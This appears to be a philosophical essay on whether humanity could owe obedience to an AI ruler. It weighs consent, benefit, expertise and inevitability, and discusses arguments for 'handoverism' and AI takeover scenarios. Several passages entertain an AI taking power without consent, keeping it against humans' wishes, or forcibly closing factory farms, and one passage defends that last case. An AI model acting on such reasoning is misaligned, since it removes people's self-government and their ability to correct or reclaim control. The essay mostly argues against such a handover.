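Hobbes thinks a condemned man may resist a punishment even if he deserves it, while Socrates thinks he must submit to his own sentence even though he does not deserve it. Neither philosopher bases his conclusion on what the prisoner deserves. Socrates's reasons depend on his relationship to Athens, so they would bind a guilty Athenian equally but would not bind a visitor from Persia in the same way. Anyone who argues that humanity must submit to an AI likewise needs reasons based on humanity's relationship to the AI rather than on what humanity deserves.

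### Losing a vote

People who lose an election normally have to let the winners govern, which means paying taxes for policies they voted against and not taking up arms. They may still complain, and they need not agree with anything the government does. This duty depends on their having had a fair chance to influence the decision and on the majority's right to make it.

The premise can fail even when everybody votes. If eleven households vote ten to one to take the eleventh family's house, the family has voted and lost, but it doesn't have to move out.

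Nobody held a vote on whether to build an AI that could rule people, so this ground would not apply if one took power. Even if 60% of the world's adults voted to put an AI in charge permanently, the other 40% could not wait a few years and try again, as losing voters usually can. People born afterwards would never have a vote. A ten-year trial would be much easier to defend, as long as people could really end it.

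### Benefits and agreements

Socrates also thought he owed Athens obedience for what it had given him. H. L. A. Hart offered a modern version of this idea in 1955, arguing that when people restrict their own freedom to keep a joint enterprise going, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. This principle explains why a passenger who can afford the fare shouldn't ride the bus for free.

Robert Nozick replied by imagining a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each of the 364 other adults spends a day playing records and telling amusing stories over it. You have enjoyed listening at your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you do not have to give up your day, because you never asked for the entertainment. Even when people do ask for a benefit, they usually owe thanks or payment for it, not obedience. For example, a woman whose surgeon saves her life does not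 have to let the surgeon decide whom she marries.

An AI that cured cancer would likewise give people a reason to be grateful, if it could deserve gratitude, but it would not gain a right to rule them. Plato has the laws compare themselves to parents, but if creating and educating someone earned their obedience, AI would owe obedience to humans. People built it and, in a sense, educated it with everything they had written.

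An agreement is a better ground, provided people made it freely and could have refused. *Crito* gives good evidence that Socrates made such an agreement to obey the laws of Athens. Any adult Athenian who disliked the city could leave and take his property. Socrates left only for military service and one trip to the games at the Isthmus. At his trial, he could have proposed banishment as his penalty.

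Most people have no real choice about whether to leave their country. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume compared a poor peasant who cannot afford to leave his country to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. People under an AI that ruled the whole world would be in the same position. Someone who clicks "I agree" to use a chatbot also does not agree to let its successors govern them.

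Hobbes required less for an agreement to be binding. He thought that someone defeated in war who promises obedience in return for life and physical freedom must keep the promise, even though the alternative was death. By this standard, people who surrendered to an AI to save their lives would have to obey it. This ground for obedience favors a conqueror more than any other, but Hobbes limited it. He held that the duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler can protect its subjects, and that a prisoner in chains has agreed to nothing and may escape by any means. He also held that a promise not to defend one's life is void, so no surrender could oblige people to let the AI kill them.

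### A ruler who knows better

Perhaps people should obey an AI because it would make better decisions than they do. Socrates argues similarly in *Crito* that an athlete should listen to his trainer or doctor rather than the crowd, or he will ruin his body.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), is the fullest recent argument for letting AI decide. It recommends eventually handing most major decisions to AI systems that think carefully about morality and change their values when they find good arguments. It argues that such systems could be more virtuous than people, because their designers, unlike evolution, can aim for virtue. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change.

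Under the proposal, people should have strong evidence before any handover that the AI systems are not secretly pursuing other aims. The systems should also be good at philosophy, hold consistent preferences and be unwilling to make their current values permanent. They should already have proved themselves on less important tasks, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current AI systems are not consistent enough.

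The essay argues that if people kept control, they would miss most of what the future could offer, because they would get hard moral questions wrong and not care much about the right answers. One of these questions is how to compare populations of different sizes. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories subtract a fixed level from each person's welfare before adding, so an extra life counts as good only if its welfare is above that level.

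| World | Value on totalism | Value on a critical-level theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with a welfare of 2 each | 2,000 | −3,000 |
| 100 people with a welfare of 15 each | 1,500 | 1,000 |

Totalism favours the larger population, but the other theory counts that population as worse than an empty world. Philosophers have not settled which theory is right, and a civilisation that followed the wrong one as it spread across the galaxy could waste nearly all its potential or do enormous harm.

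An AI could advise while people keep a veto. Bentham's Bulldog objects that giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve Carlsen's chess. That is true, but Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, while people disagree about what a society should aim for. Choosing those aims is part of governing themselves. Under Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which includes setting goals, people would not be in control if an AI chose their lives for them, even if those lives were reliably excellent.

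Even if AI would make better decisions, that alone would not give it the right to make them. A surgeon may know that a patient will die without an operation, but must not operate if the patient is a competent adult who refuses.

Bentham's Bulldog points out that people already let representatives decide for them, that children cannot vote, and that nobody asks uninformed people to choose which cancer treatments researchers should develop. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. The cancer example is better, since research policy affects everyone and needs expertise. Still, it supports only giving experts particular jobs on someone else's behalf, as a government does when it appoints a medical research council, and does not show that the experts could appoint themselves.

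### When nothing can stop it

Many people who build AI expect it to take charge whether or not anyone agrees. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a developer at one of the big AI companies who expected AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He said this was not the outcome he preferred, but he thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped and saw no alternative to AI rule once it arrived. He consoled himself that it was better than everyone dying. Teslo was struck by how casually he said this.

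Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has criticised this attitude. In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. He said people in the industry accept this future because they have "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

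People have reason to prepare for an inevitable event, but they don't have to approve of it. Residents of a town in a hurricane's path should board up their windows, but they don't have to think the hurricane is fair. Causing an inevitable outcome can also still be wrong, as it is wrong to kill people even though everyone eventually dies.

Rule by AI also depends on what people do, so it isn't inevitable in the way a hurricane is. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Teslo as saying that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. If an outside force could stop them, the outcome is avoidable. They describe a coordination problem, like that of the passengers on Jesse James's train. Believing that nothing can be done also makes people less likely to try.

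Ball gave some evidence against the prediction itself. According to The Harvard Crimson, he argued that people who believed it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to have caused far more unemployment than it has. But he admitted he could be wrong. He thought many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors.

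Bentham's Bulldog uses inevitability more carefully, arguing that AI will be so much more capable in the distant future that humans are unlikely to stay in charge, so people should try to influence which kind of AI takes over. This is sensible advice if the prediction is right, but it gives no reason to hurry. Even if a takeover is inevitable within a million years, it need not happen in the next ten. People can also try to influence which AI takes over without agreeing that any AI should.

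### Who could hand over the future

By late 2026 the idea of deliberately putting AI in charge had a name, handoverism. Unlike successionism, it does not require humans to disappear. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if people had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it shared their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction for humanity. Teslo, discussing his view, asks what democracy would mean in such a world and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

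Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI say they oppose handing human control to AI. In November, Axios reported that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Dario Amodei's reply that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

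Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest support for a handover. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements, but thinks the companies have no real plan for avoiding a handover. The only alternative he knows of that would be less bad is not to build superintelligent AI.

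Even if a company's leaders sincerely wanted a handover, they could not consent to it for anyone else. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of people working on AI safety support the idea, and adds that it is extremely unpopular with the general public. The estimate is one writer's impression, but even an exact figure would not give a few thousand specialists the right to give up other people's votes, just as constitutional lawyers have no such right.

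Governments have a better claim to speak for their citizens, but many never won a free election, and even elected governments hold power only until the next election. A worldwide referendum would be fairer still, but if 99% of people voted yes, 80 million would have refused. People can hand over their own affairs, for example by letting an AI manage their savings, and can take them back later, but no one can do this for the whole species.

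Bentham's Bulldog suggests a gradual route that would not need a single act of consent. If AI systems became conscious, people could give them political rights, and there might be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. This fits the liberal tradition of extending the vote to people who lacked it. A conscious mind with no say in the laws that govern it would have a real complaint. The essay is also right that keeping humans in charge could exclude far more beings than a handover would.

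Equal voting would be difficult because minds on computers would be easy to copy. If eight trillion of them voted alongside eight billion people, the people would have 0.1% of the votes and could lose every election. Anyone who could make a million copies of one mind overnight could also decide the result. A fair system might give AI systems guaranteed rights and some representation without counting every copy equally, much as some federations protect small states from being outvoted by large ones.

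### Whether people could take it back

Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans should be able to reverse an early handover through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Bentham's Bulldog also denies that keeping humans in power is obviously safer, because people have sometimes locked harmful institutions in place for a very long time.

This makes the two options look more alike than they are. People who keep control can hand it over later if they change their minds. Once a far more capable AI is running the courts, the armies and the power stations, people can take control back only if it lets them. Similarly, if a king with the only army promises to abdicate whenever his subjects ask, they depend on him to keep his promise. A trustworthy AI would keep such a promise. But people would most need the right to take back control if the AI turned out to be untrustworthy, and in that case the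 right would protect them least.

The essay's proposal to divide up space would leave people with more. Humans would control the solar system, and AI systems would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about the Earth than about distant galaxies, so they might lose little that they wanted. They would still need a way to hold the AI systems to the deal once those systems had nearly all the resources.

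### Whether a good result makes up for a missing say

Suppose an AI takes charge without asking anyone, ends war and poverty, and rules so wisely that after fifty years nearly everybody is glad. It might seem petty to object that there was no vote.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions, and argues that even if it matters for its own sake, the stakes could outweigh it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, so a wise AI ruler might help billions of beings for each person who lost a say.

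On the opposing view, nobody should impose values on humanity from outside, even correct ones. People make values their own by arguing about them and coming to accept them, and if a more powerful being installed the right ones, people would feel like strangers in their own society. For example, someone might be persuaded to give up meat after years of argument with her sister, but if an AI removed it from the shops, she would stop eating it without having changed her mind.

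Under colonial rule, one group claimed to govern another better than it could govern itself. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, said that his people preferred self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity. He was not claiming that they would always make better decisions than the British. Many people seem to feel the same way about AI. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a poll in which a large majority would reject a carefree life as the well-kept pets of AI, though people might answer differently if they were hungry.

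The objection to imposing values on people is much stronger, however, when they are deciding how to live than when they are deciding what to do to someone else. The Union army imposed the end of slavery on the American South, and it would be absurd to say that it should have waited for slaveholders to accept the change. If factory farming is a comparable wrong, people can't defend it by saying that they chose it. An AI that closed factory farms without a vote would therefore be easier to justify than one that also chose people's jobs, religions and spouses.

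A good result can make people glad that something happened without giving whoever did it the right to do it. If a stranger secretly sells a man's flat and invests the money so well that the owner ends up with two flats, the owner may decide not to call the police. The stranger still had no right to sell the flat.

### Submitting to whom

None of these grounds depends on anyone deserving harm, so the argument from desert works only if desert itself creates a duty to accept the harm, and it does not seem to. If a burglar deserves five years in prison and his neighbour locks him in a cellar for five years, the burglar is still entitled to break down the door. Perhaps he would have to submit to a court, but if Socrates was right about why, he would have to submit even if he were innocent.

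A defender of the premise could argue that a murderer whom nobody suspects may have a duty to turn himself in, while an innocent man has no such duty. This example suggests that guilt can sometimes help create a duty to submit. But the murderer owes this duty to the victim's family and to the community whose law he broke. He fulfils it by going to the police, and he has no duty to let just anyone kill him. He also doesn't have to accept more punishment than he deserves, or offer up his children to be punished with him.

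If humans have wronged animals, they owe it to the animals to stop. An AI is not the victim and has no authority to punish anyone on the victims' behalf, so humans do not owe it to an AI to suffer as the animals did.

An AI might instead act as the animals' defender. If a man is beating a dog and a passer-by grabs his arm, the man has no right to punch the passer-by. Similarly, a farmer might have no right to fight an AI that was opening the cages. This duty not to resist is more plausible, but it comes from liability, not desert, since it would apply even to a farmer who blamelessly believed that chickens feel nothing. The duty covers only the force needed to free the birds. If the AI then attacked the farmer and his children, they could defend themselves, and by Hobbes's reasoning the farmer could do so even if he deserved to die.
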